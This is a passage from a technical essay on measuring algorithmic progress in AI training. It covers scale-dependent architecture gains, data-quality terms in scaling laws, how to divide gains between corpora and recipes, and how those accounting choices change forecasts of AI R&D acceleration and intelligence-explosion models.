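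Small errors in the slopes also produce large errors at that distance. Changing the gap between the exponents by 25% gives totals from 485× to 35,860× if the curves still pass through the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if A stays fixed instead. The narrower range is the better guide, because holding A fixed means the curves no longer match the measured losses. Revisions have also changed the central figure. The ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a total of 6,930×, about twice the current one.

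The design could bias the result in either direction. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might improve the LSTM's slope. However, short passages hide one of the transformer's main strengths, its use of long contexts. A plain 2012-style LSTM suits a history of progress, but results from it are weak evidence about recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM was competitive with transformers in a comparison spanning 672 training runs.

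Ho and colleagues used published models to estimate a much smaller gain for the transformer of 7.2× (95% interval 3.3× to 45.7×). Their statistical model already includes steady yearly progress, so that trend may account for some of the transformer's advantage. They also cite a direct comparison in which a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation model using 61 times less compute. This shows a gain of this order is possible at a modest scale, though it doesn't confirm 352×.

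More recent experiments support the general idea with a shorter extrapolation. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, made transformers deeper partway through training. The efficiency gain over a standard transformer was 1.55× at 10^20 FLOP and 1.8× at 1.2 × 10^21. The larger run used eight times as much compute as any run in the fit, and its loss matched the prediction. They project a gain of 2.7× at 10^25 FLOP, again far beyond the scale they tested.

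The same model, with 7.4 billion parameters, matched the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on the CORE score with about a twentieth of the compute. The 20× is based on benchmark scores and the 1.8× on loss, so dividing one by the other doesn't give the exact contribution of other changes. Still, most of the 20× must have come from other changes since 2020, including changes in the training data. Reporting the 20× as the gain from the new architecture would credit it with much of the progress in training data.

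### How the reference changes the rate

A gain that grows with scale can produce a rate of progress without any new invention. Suppose developers adopt a modern transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, then change only the amount of training compute for several years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates progress across these models against two references.

Compared with LSTMs, efficiency improves by about 63% a year, because the transformer's steeper slope gives larger models a larger gain. The formula above gives this rate if compute grows about 3.5-fold a year, since 3.5^0.39 ≈ 1.63. Compared with a dense transformer, the mixture-of-experts design has the same 2× efficiency advantage every year, so the rate of improvement is 0%.

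Both rates are correct. An LSTM developer trying to keep up would fall further behind each year, and multiplying each year's compute by that year's gain gives the right effective compute relative to LSTMs. But the 63% doesn't measure how fast researchers find improvements, because in this example they found none after the first year.

These cases are hard to distinguish in studies of published models because later models are usually also larger. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the scaling exponents changed over time. These fitted the data about as well as their preferred version, which had fixed exponents and steady yearly gains, so they could not determine from the data which version was right.

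The 0% depends on the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant 2× gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from the research organisation Forethought, cites two papers in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other 20× at 10^20 FLOP. If either is right, the sequence would also show progress against the dense transformer, and the paper's total would be too low. The disagreement between the two estimates is a reason not to rely on a single number.

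Holding the scale fixed gives another rate. Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the LSTM study to compare projected efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025. The gain is 21,400× if compute rises as it did in reality, and 155× if every run stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155× gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

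A published gain therefore needs a stated reference method and amount of training compute. For a scale-dependent improvement, an account can list the gain at the scale where developers adopted it, and list any later growth separately as a joint result of the method and the added compute. By the earlier figures, the transformer would be listed at about 91×, its extrapolated gain at 2017 levels of compute.

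## Why a data term is hard to add to effective-compute models

A data term is hard to add to an effective-compute model because the quality of a corpus is hard to estimate. If an analyst had a number for each corpus's quality, putting it into the scaling law would take only simple algebra, and with unlimited text it would give an exact answer. A scale-dependent architecture, by contrast, has no single compute multiplier.

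### A quality factor in the scaling law

Let q be the number of reference-corpus tokens that one token of a new corpus is worth. If q = 2, each new token does the work of two old ones. Chinchilla's law then becomes

L = E + A/N^α + B/(qD)^β

where L is the loss on the same test text for both corpora. The developer still processes D tokens, so the training compute is still C = 6ND.

Let D′ = qD be the effective number of tokens. The loss depends only on N and D′, and the budget becomes 6ND′ = qC. A developer with the better corpus and compute C can therefore choose from the same values of N and D′ as a developer with the reference corpus and compute qC, and can reach the same lowest loss. The compute-equivalent gain is exactly q at every budget.

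The developer has to adjust the model's size to get the full gain. With the corrected constants for Chinchilla's law, doubling q makes the optimal model about 43% larger and cuts its training tokens by about 30%. A developer who keeps the old size and token count gains 1.9× instead of 2×. With q = 10, the gain without adjustment is 6.2× instead of 10×.

The result also depends on having enough text and on q staying the same across model sizes. Under these conditions, a data term would be as convenient as any other compute multiplier.

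### Why published losses cannot separate data from methods

In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues put their yearly data-efficiency factor in the same place in the equation. Suppose that better methods raise the value of a token at a rate m each year, and better corpora raise it at a rate k. Effective data is then

D_eff = D · exp(m(Y − Y₀)) · exp(k(Y − Y₀)) = D · exp((m + k)(Y − Y₀))

Only the sum m + k affects the loss. For example, m = 0.9 and k = 0 predict the same loss for every model as m = 0.3 and k = 0.6. Adding more models to the dataset would not help separate m from k, because all models from the same year get the same two factors.

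The parameter term creates a similar ambiguity. If a new method makes each parameter worth p old ones, the same substitution gives an effective compute of pqC. When developers choose the best model size for their budget, the loss they reach depends on p and q only through the product pq. An analyst can tell p from q mainly from models that are too large or too small for their data. This may be one reason small changes to the 2024 fit shifted so much credit between parameters and data.

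Measuring k separately would solve the first problem. Someone could train one recipe on corpora from different years, estimate how fast the corpora improved, and subtract that rate from the sum. The result would be accurate only if the sum were accurate too.

### When dataset size and quality move together

The 2024 equation gives every developer in a given year the same efficiency. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, adds a term ε for whatever makes one developer's use of data better or worse than the yearly trend. Leaving out model size and irreducible loss, the law in logarithms is

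ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year(Y − Y₀) − βε

and the yearly rate of progress is β_year/β. The published record does not include ε, so a regression assigns its effect to the variables that move with it. If developers with more data also have better data or methods, the regression credits the whole benefit to the amount of data. The estimate of β is then too high and the rate of progress too low. If developers with better data or methods use less data, the error goes the other way.

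Either pattern is plausible. Whitfill suggests that companies with strong data engineering also tend to have good algorithms, but that a company already ahead of its rivals has less reason to collect more data. Filtering could also cause the second pattern. A strict filter raises quality but cuts the number of tokens, so if developers train only on the remaining tokens, progress will look faster than it was.

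Whitfill simulated the effect using the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study. With a true rate of 45% a year, the regression estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between ε and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much developers are assumed to differ, and Whitfill warns against taking them too seriously.

The suggestion that the 2024 study overstated progress ninefold comes from comparing two values of β. Controlled experiments give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04, and a β that is too small makes β_year/β too large. The comparison is weak evidence because Ho and colleagues left irreducible loss out of their preferred equation. Power-law terms fitted to the whole loss have smaller exponents than terms fitted only to the reducible part. The omission would shrink β_year as well as β, so their ratio could stay about the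 same. Ho and colleagues report that including irreducible loss made no practical difference to their rate. Whitfill also calls the factor of nine a first-pass estimate.

Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random. An analyst limited to published models could look for an outside event that changed developers' compute without changing the quality of their methods or data.

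### When the filtered text runs out

Even a correctly measured q applies only while there is enough text. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats training with unlimited and limited data as separate cases. A filter removes text, so it can move a developer from the first case to the second.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and a filter that keeps the best trillion, with q = 2. The filtered text is worth 2 trillion ordinary tokens. At 20 effective tokens per parameter, it suits a model with 100 billion parameters, and one pass over it takes

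6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

Up to this budget, the filter's gain is 2×. With a larger budget, a developer who makes a single pass over the filtered text can only enlarge the model, while a developer using the unfiltered pool can also add tokens. Applying the corrected constants to both gives these gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Filter's compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Up to about 6 × 10^23 | 2.0× |
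| 3 × 10^24 | 1.7× |
| 6 × 10^24 | 1.3× |
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.0× |
| 3 × 10^25 | 0.6× |

The filter stops helping at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and does harm beyond that. A sensible developer would loosen it at a much smaller budget. The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget, and a data term has to include the amount of text as well as q.

The filtered text runs out even sooner if the developer wants a small model that takes little compute to run. At 200 effective tokens per parameter, the model has 10 billion parameters and the text runs out at 6 × 10^22 FLOP.

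Repeating the text has the opposite effect. If four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, the trillion tokens are worth about 8 trillion and suit a model with 400 billion parameters. The limit rises 16-fold, to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes later work that makes repetition more useful, for example by using about 30 times the usual weight decay. In the paper's own experiments, one training run matched models trained on up to 24 times as much unique DNA or crystal data. Methods like these are algorithms, but they also make strict filtering more valuable, because the filtered data can be usefully repeated more times. The gain from filtering then depends on the training method, and the simple quality factor does not account for this dependence.

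In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) measured how a filter's advantage disappears as training continues. They trained models to match images with captions, starting from a pool of 128 million pairs. A popular filter kept about a tenth of the pool. After training on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, models using the filtered data scored an average of 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks than models using the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million, when models using the filtered data had seen each pair more than 30 times, models using the unfiltered pool scored higher.

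The best cut-off also loosened as training runs got longer. The fitted curves predicted the highest ImageNet accuracy from keeping the top 10% of pairs for runs of up to 100 million pairs, the top 20% for runs of 100 to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs.

Goyal and colleagues put data quality in the exponent of their scaling law, not in a multiplier q on the number of examples. Error is proportional to n^b, where n is the number of examples seen. They estimated b at −0.18 for the best tenth of the data and −0.10 for the worst of the four slices tested. Each repetition moves b closer to zero. No constant q can represent the difference between slices, because the better slice's advantage grows with fresh data and then shrinks with repetition.

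The exact crossover points probably do not apply to language models. Goyal and colleagues studied models that learn by comparing each image with many captions, so doubling the pool roughly quadruples the possible comparisons. They note that the filtered data might stay ahead for longer with a larger pool.

### Quality depends on the test, and most corpora are secret

A company's published results show how much a compute multiplier can depend on the test. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's own model with four open-weight models on private code, research papers and mathematical reasoning. These are its gains over two of them:

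| Compared with | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48× | 45× | 127× |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47× | 35× | 15× |

Nemotron and DeepSeek are about equally efficient on code, but Nemotron appears more than eight times as efficient on mathematics. Magic attributes its lead over these two rivals to algorithmic efficiency, but the comparison does not hold the training data fixed. Nemotron's better result on mathematics could come from a training corpus with more mathematics.

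Using one test for every model removes this source of variation, but outsiders still don't know what the developers trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses results that OpenAI published for 13 of its base models, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. An outsider can't tell from the losses alone whether the acceleration came from more compute, better methods or training text that more closely resembled OpenAI's code. Measuring q would require training models with a known recipe on each corpus, which nobody outside the company can do.

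### Attempts to fit a quality term

Researchers can avoid the secrecy problem by making corpora whose quality they control. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, started with C4, assigned it a quality of Q = 1, and damaged a known share of its documents by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. With a quarter of the documents damaged, Q is 0.75. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens at seven levels of quality, then fitted

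L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ)

Because D^β Q^γ = (Q^(γ/β) D)^β, the multiplier on the number of tokens is

q = Q^(γ/β)

The value of a token depends on γ/β. For language modelling, both exponents were about 0.40, so q was roughly equal to Q. A corpus with half its documents damaged was therefore about as useful as the undamaged half alone, and the damaged documents added almost nothing. Subramanyam and colleagues nevertheless interpret a γ below 1 as evidence that the models tolerate moderate damage.

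Damage reduced the value of the data less in their translation experiment. There, γ was 0.17 and β was 0.25, so a corpus with half its sentence pairs damaged kept about 62% of its value. They also damaged the data differently, replacing words with blanks rather than with random words.

These experiments show that a quality term can work when quality means a known amount of random damage. But web pages differ in ways that are harder to measure. For example, a model may learn very little from an advert even if its text is undamaged. The scale also stops at Q = 1, so no value of Q can represent a corpus better than C4. Each task used a single model size, so the experiments could not test whether quality matters more for small models.

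A second approach estimates quality from the text itself. Chang, Paltenghi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Parameter-Constrained Language Models with Quality Data*, define the quality-adjusted number of tokens as

D_q = D · exp(c₁ · diversity + c₂ · syntheticity)

Chang and colleagues measure diversity by how well the text compresses, and syntheticity by how much it resembles model-written text. An analyst could calculate both for a new corpus without training a model on it. But the researchers fitted their law to average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks, so the weights c₁ and c₂ reflect how useful each property was for those tasks. A test of factual knowledge could give different weights.

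Other work suggests a multiplier on D may be the wrong form. *ScalingFilter* (2024) reports that loss falls faster with model size on Wikipedia and books than on unfiltered web pages, and uses this difference to select text. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), researchers trained image classifiers on synthetic images. A simple power law with a quality term fitted poorly when they included the worst images, so they switched to a form in which low quality limits the benefit of adding more data. If quality changes an exponent or sets such a limit, its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. A constant q may still be a good approximation over a narrow range of budgets.

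### Training old and new recipes on old and new corpora

Researchers can train the same recipes on different corpora and compare the results instead of assuming a formula for quality. Patel and Han did this in their September 2026 essay, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, where they put the gain from data at 12.0× and from recipes at 3.7×. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3. The first corpus was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that had received enough upvotes on Reddit, and the last was Ultra-FineWeb.

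Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, the same batch size and passages of 2,048 tokens. Patel and Han trained models at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, and varied the model size at each budget to find the best balance between parameters and tokens. They tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a rule to set it for the others. For OLMo 2 they used the settings its developers had published for small models.

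They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. To calculate a gain, they took the score of the older recipe or corpus at a given budget and found the smallest budget at which the newer one matched it.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | One-standard-deviation range | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 1.51× | 1.45–1.57× | 12.0× |
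| Recipe only | 1.24× | 1.19–1.29× | 3.7× |
| Both together | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× | About 15× |

The measured joint gain is well short of the 44× product and only slightly larger than the gain from data alone.

Some corpora did worse than older ones. The Pile, for example, scored well below OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including patents, legal opinions and code, much of which helps little on OLMES. The ranking might well have been different on a test of coding or legal knowledge.

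The experiment also stopped just before the oldest corpus, OpenWebText, would have run out. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 5.8 billion tokens, and OpenWebText would last until about 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The 12.0× gain therefore comes almost entirely from data quality. In a much larger run, newer corpora would also have the advantage of size. However, Patel and Han expect quality to matter less to large models because they have enough capacity to learn from weaker text. Their experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

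The 3.7× for recipes may also be a poor estimate for large models. Patel and Han argue that much recipe research has been valuable because it made large training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. Small runs seldom have problems such as instability, so the experiment captures little of the benefit of solving them. The experiment also left out tokenizers, long contexts, synthetic data and text written by human experts.

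One reader replied that the comparison should have used perplexity, which is derived from loss and is the usual measure for comparing pre-trained models. Using perplexity would have reduced the noise, but the result would then have depended on the choice of test text, a problem *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also warns about. The latest revision of that paper cites Patel and Han's experiment in suggesting that newer corpora could have a larger effect than the threefold range it gives for most older ones.

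### Why the joint gain is smaller than the product

Across all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus, additive effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Patel and Han took this as a sign that the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, which seems hard to reconcile with a joint gain of 15× instead of 44×.

The two results are compatible. Suppose scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so that adding points to a score is equivalent to multiplying compute. Suppose also that recipes and corpora improve in six even steps, and that each improvement helps less as the other gets better, by just enough to reduce the final gain from 44× to 15×. This interaction would account for only about 3% of the variation in scores across the grid, and nearly all the rest would come from the large differences between old and new corpora. The real experiment left 12% of the variation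 unexplained, which is more than enough to include both an interaction of this size and noise.

The method might also have caused some of the shortfall. For a gain of 44×, the newest combination would have to match the oldest one's 10^19-FLOP score with about 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP. A compute-optimal model at that budget has about 44 million parameters and may score near chance regardless of its recipe or corpus. The learning rates may have suited some combinations better than others. Patel and Han chose model sizes by loss, and those sizes may not give the best benchmark scores.

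The grid contains only one run per combination, so noise makes it a weak test of these explanations. The curves behind the gains used at least three runs. Patel and Han had to extrapolate the gains for two of the intermediate cases, the NeoX recipe and the Pile, but the extrapolation can't explain the gap between the 2019 and 2025 endpoints.

Gains can overlap even when the data does not change. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* replaced individual components of a modern transformer with older ones and measured the resulting loss of efficiency. Multiplying the separate effects, including the change from an LSTM to a transformer, predicted a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. For four refinements made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×.

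The researchers suggest an analogy with cars. A Model T engine might work worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the other parts would not suit it. Replacing one part at a time would then exaggerate how much each new part had improved the car.

The size of the overlap is uncertain here too. The figures of 7.9× and 1.33× come from fitted scaling curves. Individual training runs gave 5.9× and 2.7×, which makes the overlap larger for the full set of changes but much smaller for the four refinements.

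A modeller who adds a data term should be careful about multiplying it by a separately measured gain from algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiment, multiplying the two would overstate the total by a factor of three.

### Dividing a joint gain

An analyst who accepts the 15× still has to decide how much of it to credit to data. If both separate gains start from the 2019 recipe and corpus, common rules give these answers:

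| Rule | Credit to data | Credit to recipes | Data's share of the log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the corpus first | 12.0× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Change the recipe first | 4.1× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Average the two orders (Shapley values) | 7.0× | 2.2× | 72% |
| Divide in proportion to the separate log gains | 5.9× | 2.5× | 66% |

In each row, the two credits multiply to about 15×. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the shares add up to 100%. The first two rules give all the overlap to whichever improvement came first. Shapley values divide it equally, and the last rule divides it in proportion to each separate gain.

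Data's share also depends on the choice of unit. The new corpus alone saves 92% of the compute, the new recipe alone saves 73%, and both together save 93%. If an analyst applies Shapley values to the fraction of compute saved instead of its logarithm, data's share is 60% instead of 72%.

Data gets more than half the credit under all of these rules, so it contributed more in this experiment whichever rule is used. The multiplier a modeller would use for data is much less certain, ranging from 4.1× to 12.0×.

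Erdil and Besiroglu chose Shapley values for their study of image classifiers because no other rule has the same combination of desirable properties, including that the shares add up to the whole improvement and that factors with identical effects get equal credit. The results still depend on which models the analyst compares. Algorithms received 25% of the credit for the improvement between one pair of classifiers and 71% between another.

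The shares can also depend on how many factors the analyst lists. If a gain from reinforcement learning requires both a new method and a set of tasks, Shapley values give each half the credit. If the analyst also counts the capable starting model that the gain requires, each of the three gets a third.

No attribution rule can separate factors that a study has measured only in combination. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values to divide the fall in perplexity between models, and gave data efficiency 35.9% of the credit for the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM. Their data-efficiency factor combines better methods with better text, and averaging over more orderings of the factors cannot divide the 35.9% between the two. Separating them requires training both the old and the new method on both the old and the new corpus. If a study published the compute that each of the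 four combinations needs to reach the same score, readers could apply any attribution rule to the results.

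## What each accounting choice implies for forecasts

The rule for dividing past gains between data and algorithms matters most for forecasts, because the two may not keep improving at the same pace. Different rules can therefore lead to very different forecasts from the same six years of history.

### One history, several projections

In Patel and Han's experiment, newer recipes and corpora together reduced the compute needed by 1.57× a year, and newer recipes alone by 1.24×. A forecaster who expects both to keep improving at this pace would project a gain of 1.57^6 ≈ 15× over the next six years. If gains from data stop but recipes keep improving at the same rate, the projection falls to 1.24^6 ≈ 3.6×. These figures are only illustrations, because they come from runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

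Even 3.6× may be too high if data stops improving. A developer in that position will already have a modern corpus, and when the corpus was changed first, six years of better recipes added only about 1.25×.

| Account of the same history | Yearly rate | Projected gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes and data both continue | 1.57× | 15× |
| Data stops, recipes continue at their separate rate | 1.24× | 3.6× |
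| Data stops, recipes add what they added on the newest corpus | 1.04× | 1.25× |
| Separate gains multiplied as if they did not overlap | 1.87× | 44× |
| Joint rate called "algorithmic" and a data term added to it | 2.37× | about 180× |

The last projection is the largest because it counts the whole gain from data twice.

How much the accounting choice changes a predicted date depends on how fast training compute grows. Suppose some capability needs 100 times today's effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers reach that level in 2.5 years with joint progress and in 2.9 years with recipe progress alone. If training compute stays constant, they take 10 and 21 years, respectively. The boundary between data and algorithms therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects a slowdown in chips or investment than to one who expects computing budgets to keep rising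 quickly.

Changes in estimated rates have already moved published forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared training compute with the human brain, had a median of around 2050 for transformative AI. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites an argument that this median may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated software progress. Davidson's Full Takeoff Model originally pointed to 2040. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), updating Davidson's model with newer, faster rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

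### Returns to research effort

The boundary matters even more in models of a software intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that improves their own software, and the improved systems do still more research, without additional chips. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends largely on the returns to research effort, r. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so efficiency doubles if r is 1 and quadruples if r is 2.

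Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency, E is research effort at a given time and θ is a constant. The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become to find as software gets better, and λ measures how much progress rises with effort. The returns are r = λ/β.

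Once AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute c, effort is E = cA, because better software lets the same chips do more research. Putting this into the equation gives a growth rate of

θ × c^λ × A^(λ − β)

Each improvement raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, and lowers it if r is below 1.

When effort grows steadily, the equation implies that the logarithm of efficiency grows r times as fast as the logarithm of effort, so researchers can estimate r by dividing efficiency's growth rate by effort's. Suppose efficiency has risen 16-fold (four doublings) while effort has risen fourfold (two doublings). Then r is 2. If an analyst instead credits two of the four efficiency doublings to data as a separate input, algorithms have improved only fourfold. Measured effort is unchanged, so r falls to 1.

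Moving half of the log gains in this way always halves the estimate of r, so an r of 1.4 would become 0.7, which is below the threshold. The estimate would fall less if the analyst also removed data workers from the measure of effort and the number of data workers had been growing faster than the number of researchers.

A lower r for algorithms does not by itself rule out an explosion, because automated researchers might improve data as well. If research effort drives both, each kind of progress has its own returns and the condition becomes

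r_algorithms + r_data > 1

In the example, the sum is still 2. The lower figure is right only if data improves for reasons AI research can't speed up, such as hiring more human experts. An analyst who separates data from algorithms therefore also has to estimate how much AI research improves data.

### How current models treat data

Epoch AI's returns model has research effort as its only input. Its best evidence comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change. The researchers measured effort by the number of tests, and progress by the extra computing time that would have improved playing strength by the same amount. They estimated r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a value above it.

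They also studied image recognition, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical software. The median estimates of r were above 1 in all four fields, but none was significantly above 1, and each came from a single average growth rate. They measured research effort as the number of people who had published relevant papers. Someone who cleaned up the labels in an image dataset was therefore counted only if the work led to a paper, but any resulting gain in accuracy could still raise the estimated returns.

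Most estimates of r for language models have started from software progress of 3× a year, the rate in Ho's 2024 study. Ho now prefers 10×, and writes that the change should raise estimates of r several-fold. If r is calculated as a simple ratio of growth rates, the change would roughly double the estimates, since ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1. Counting data separately from algorithms could cancel nearly all of this increase. If half of the log gain in the 10× came from data, algorithms would account for √10 ≈ 3.2× a year, close to the original 3×.

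Ho also has a reason to lower r that is unrelated to data. If much of the measured progress came from training a few scale-dependent designs with more compute, models that attribute it to researchers overestimate what researchers can do with a fixed stock of chips. Ho calls this a compute bottleneck. Given both corrections, he considers an explosion less likely than he did before, though still possible.

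Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, explicitly counts better data as an efficiency gain. They estimate that, once AI systems can automate AI research, training could become 10^6 to 10^16 times more efficient before reaching its limits. They treat each factor of ten as a year of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about 10× a year. In their simulations, an explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing at least three years of progress into one year or less, and about a 20% chance of compressing at least ten years into that time.

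The data assumption affects the upper end of this forecast most. If half the possible orders of magnitude required data that automated researchers could not produce, 3 to 8 would remain. Software alone could then supply at most eight years of progress at the recent pace, so the ten-year outcome would be impossible. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimates of the limits involve a lot of guesswork.

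The conversion into years is also easy to misread, because their 10× a year covers training compute and software together, whereas Ho's 10× is for software alone. If software improved tenfold and training compute grew fourfold each year, effective compute would grow 40-fold a year, and a gain of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude would equal 3.7 to 10 years of progress.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate coding and research, divides research effort into coding labour, compute for experiments and "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them). Its model has no variable for data. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, explains that the model implicitly assumes data progress is proportional to algorithmic progress. Lifland guessed that modelling data would make timelines "a bit" longer, at least if synthetic data proves hard to rely on fully.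 Partly for this reason, Lifland's own median for full automation of coding was mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) revised the model in August, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* repeats the statement about data unchanged. The forecasters now also simulate the training run needed to put software improvements into a new model, and this delay makes very fast takeoffs less likely. A better corpus is subject to the same delay, since it improves nothing until a developer trains on it.

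In November, the forecast dates moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect an AI system that can replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. One of their methods uses the existing model and its parameter distributions but discards simulations that don't match recent evidence, so it keeps the assumption about data. Its median is February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028.

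How much the assumption matters depends on how data and algorithms combine. Suppose each has supplied half of the log gains, and automation makes algorithmic research ten times as fast but leaves data at its old pace. Software progress then becomes (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as fast, which is still a large speedup, though well short of the 10 times it would reach if data kept up. But if new methods are useless without new tasks to train on, as in the early days of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, slow progress on data could prevent nearly all of the speedup.

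### The acceleration at Anthropic

The recent evidence behind the November forecasts also raises an accounting dispute. METR, which evaluates AI systems and their risks, had access to internal information at Anthropic and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4× when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance.

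That share depends on which inputs are in the account. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for their experiments. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If effective labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55% of the increase. Some of that 55% comes from newly hired people, and the rest comes from AI. Tadepalli concludes that counting R&D compute brings AI's share below 50%.

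Lifland and colleagues converted METR's estimates into a 1.7× acceleration due to AI, which is roughly 2^0.8 and corresponds to a share of 80%. A share of 50% would give 2^0.5 ≈ 1.4×. A forecaster who kept only the simulations that matched 1.4× instead of 1.7× would select slower ones.

Data could be treated like R&D compute in this account. If Anthropic had also bought many more training environments, some of the acceleration would be attributed to the suppliers. If its own AI agents had built them, that share would count as AI speeding up AI research.

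The distinction matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy refers to it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a threshold in the policy that applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to the automation of research, and not to faster growth in compute or "other inputs". Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. An assessor who counted purchased data as another input could reach a different answer from one who counted all data work as research, even with the same models and the same measured speed.

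### Whether data gains could speed up

People produce much of the most valuable new data, and automating research does not increase the hours they can work. A lawyer, for example, can mark up only a limited number of contracts in a week. Real-world feedback can be even slower. If a model practises planning clinical trials or advertising campaigns, the results may take months or years, however quickly it writes the plans.

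The supply of web text sets another limit. Under Chinchilla's rule, the optimal number of training tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute, so a developer whose compute quadruples each year needs twice as many tokens each year. Starting from 15 trillion, it would need 240 trillion after four years, which is the size of the whole unfiltered DataComp-LM pool. Patel and Han warn that pre-training progress could stall if synthetic text adds little, although they say they have no particular reason to expect that.

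The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in training data look like choices that automated researchers could test by training small models on different versions of the data and keeping whichever worked best. Patel and Han accept that progress from better data might therefore speed up a lot once AI systems do the research.

Li and colleagues' experiments partly support this reply, since small models were enough to rank most filters. But the FineWeb team used far more compute on such tests than on running its finished classifier. Automated researchers with the same chips could choose better experiments without being able to run many more. In this kind of work, they would also still be selecting from text that already exists.

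The compute bottleneck applies mainly to scale-dependent designs, and Ho suggests that an explosion might get around it "just by building better RL [reinforcement learning] environments". He notes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data quality explains this better than scale-dependent designs do. He also accepts that data improvements might themselves depend on scale. If careful data selection matters less for larger models, as Patel and Han expect, that weakens his argument more for pre-training text than for environments.

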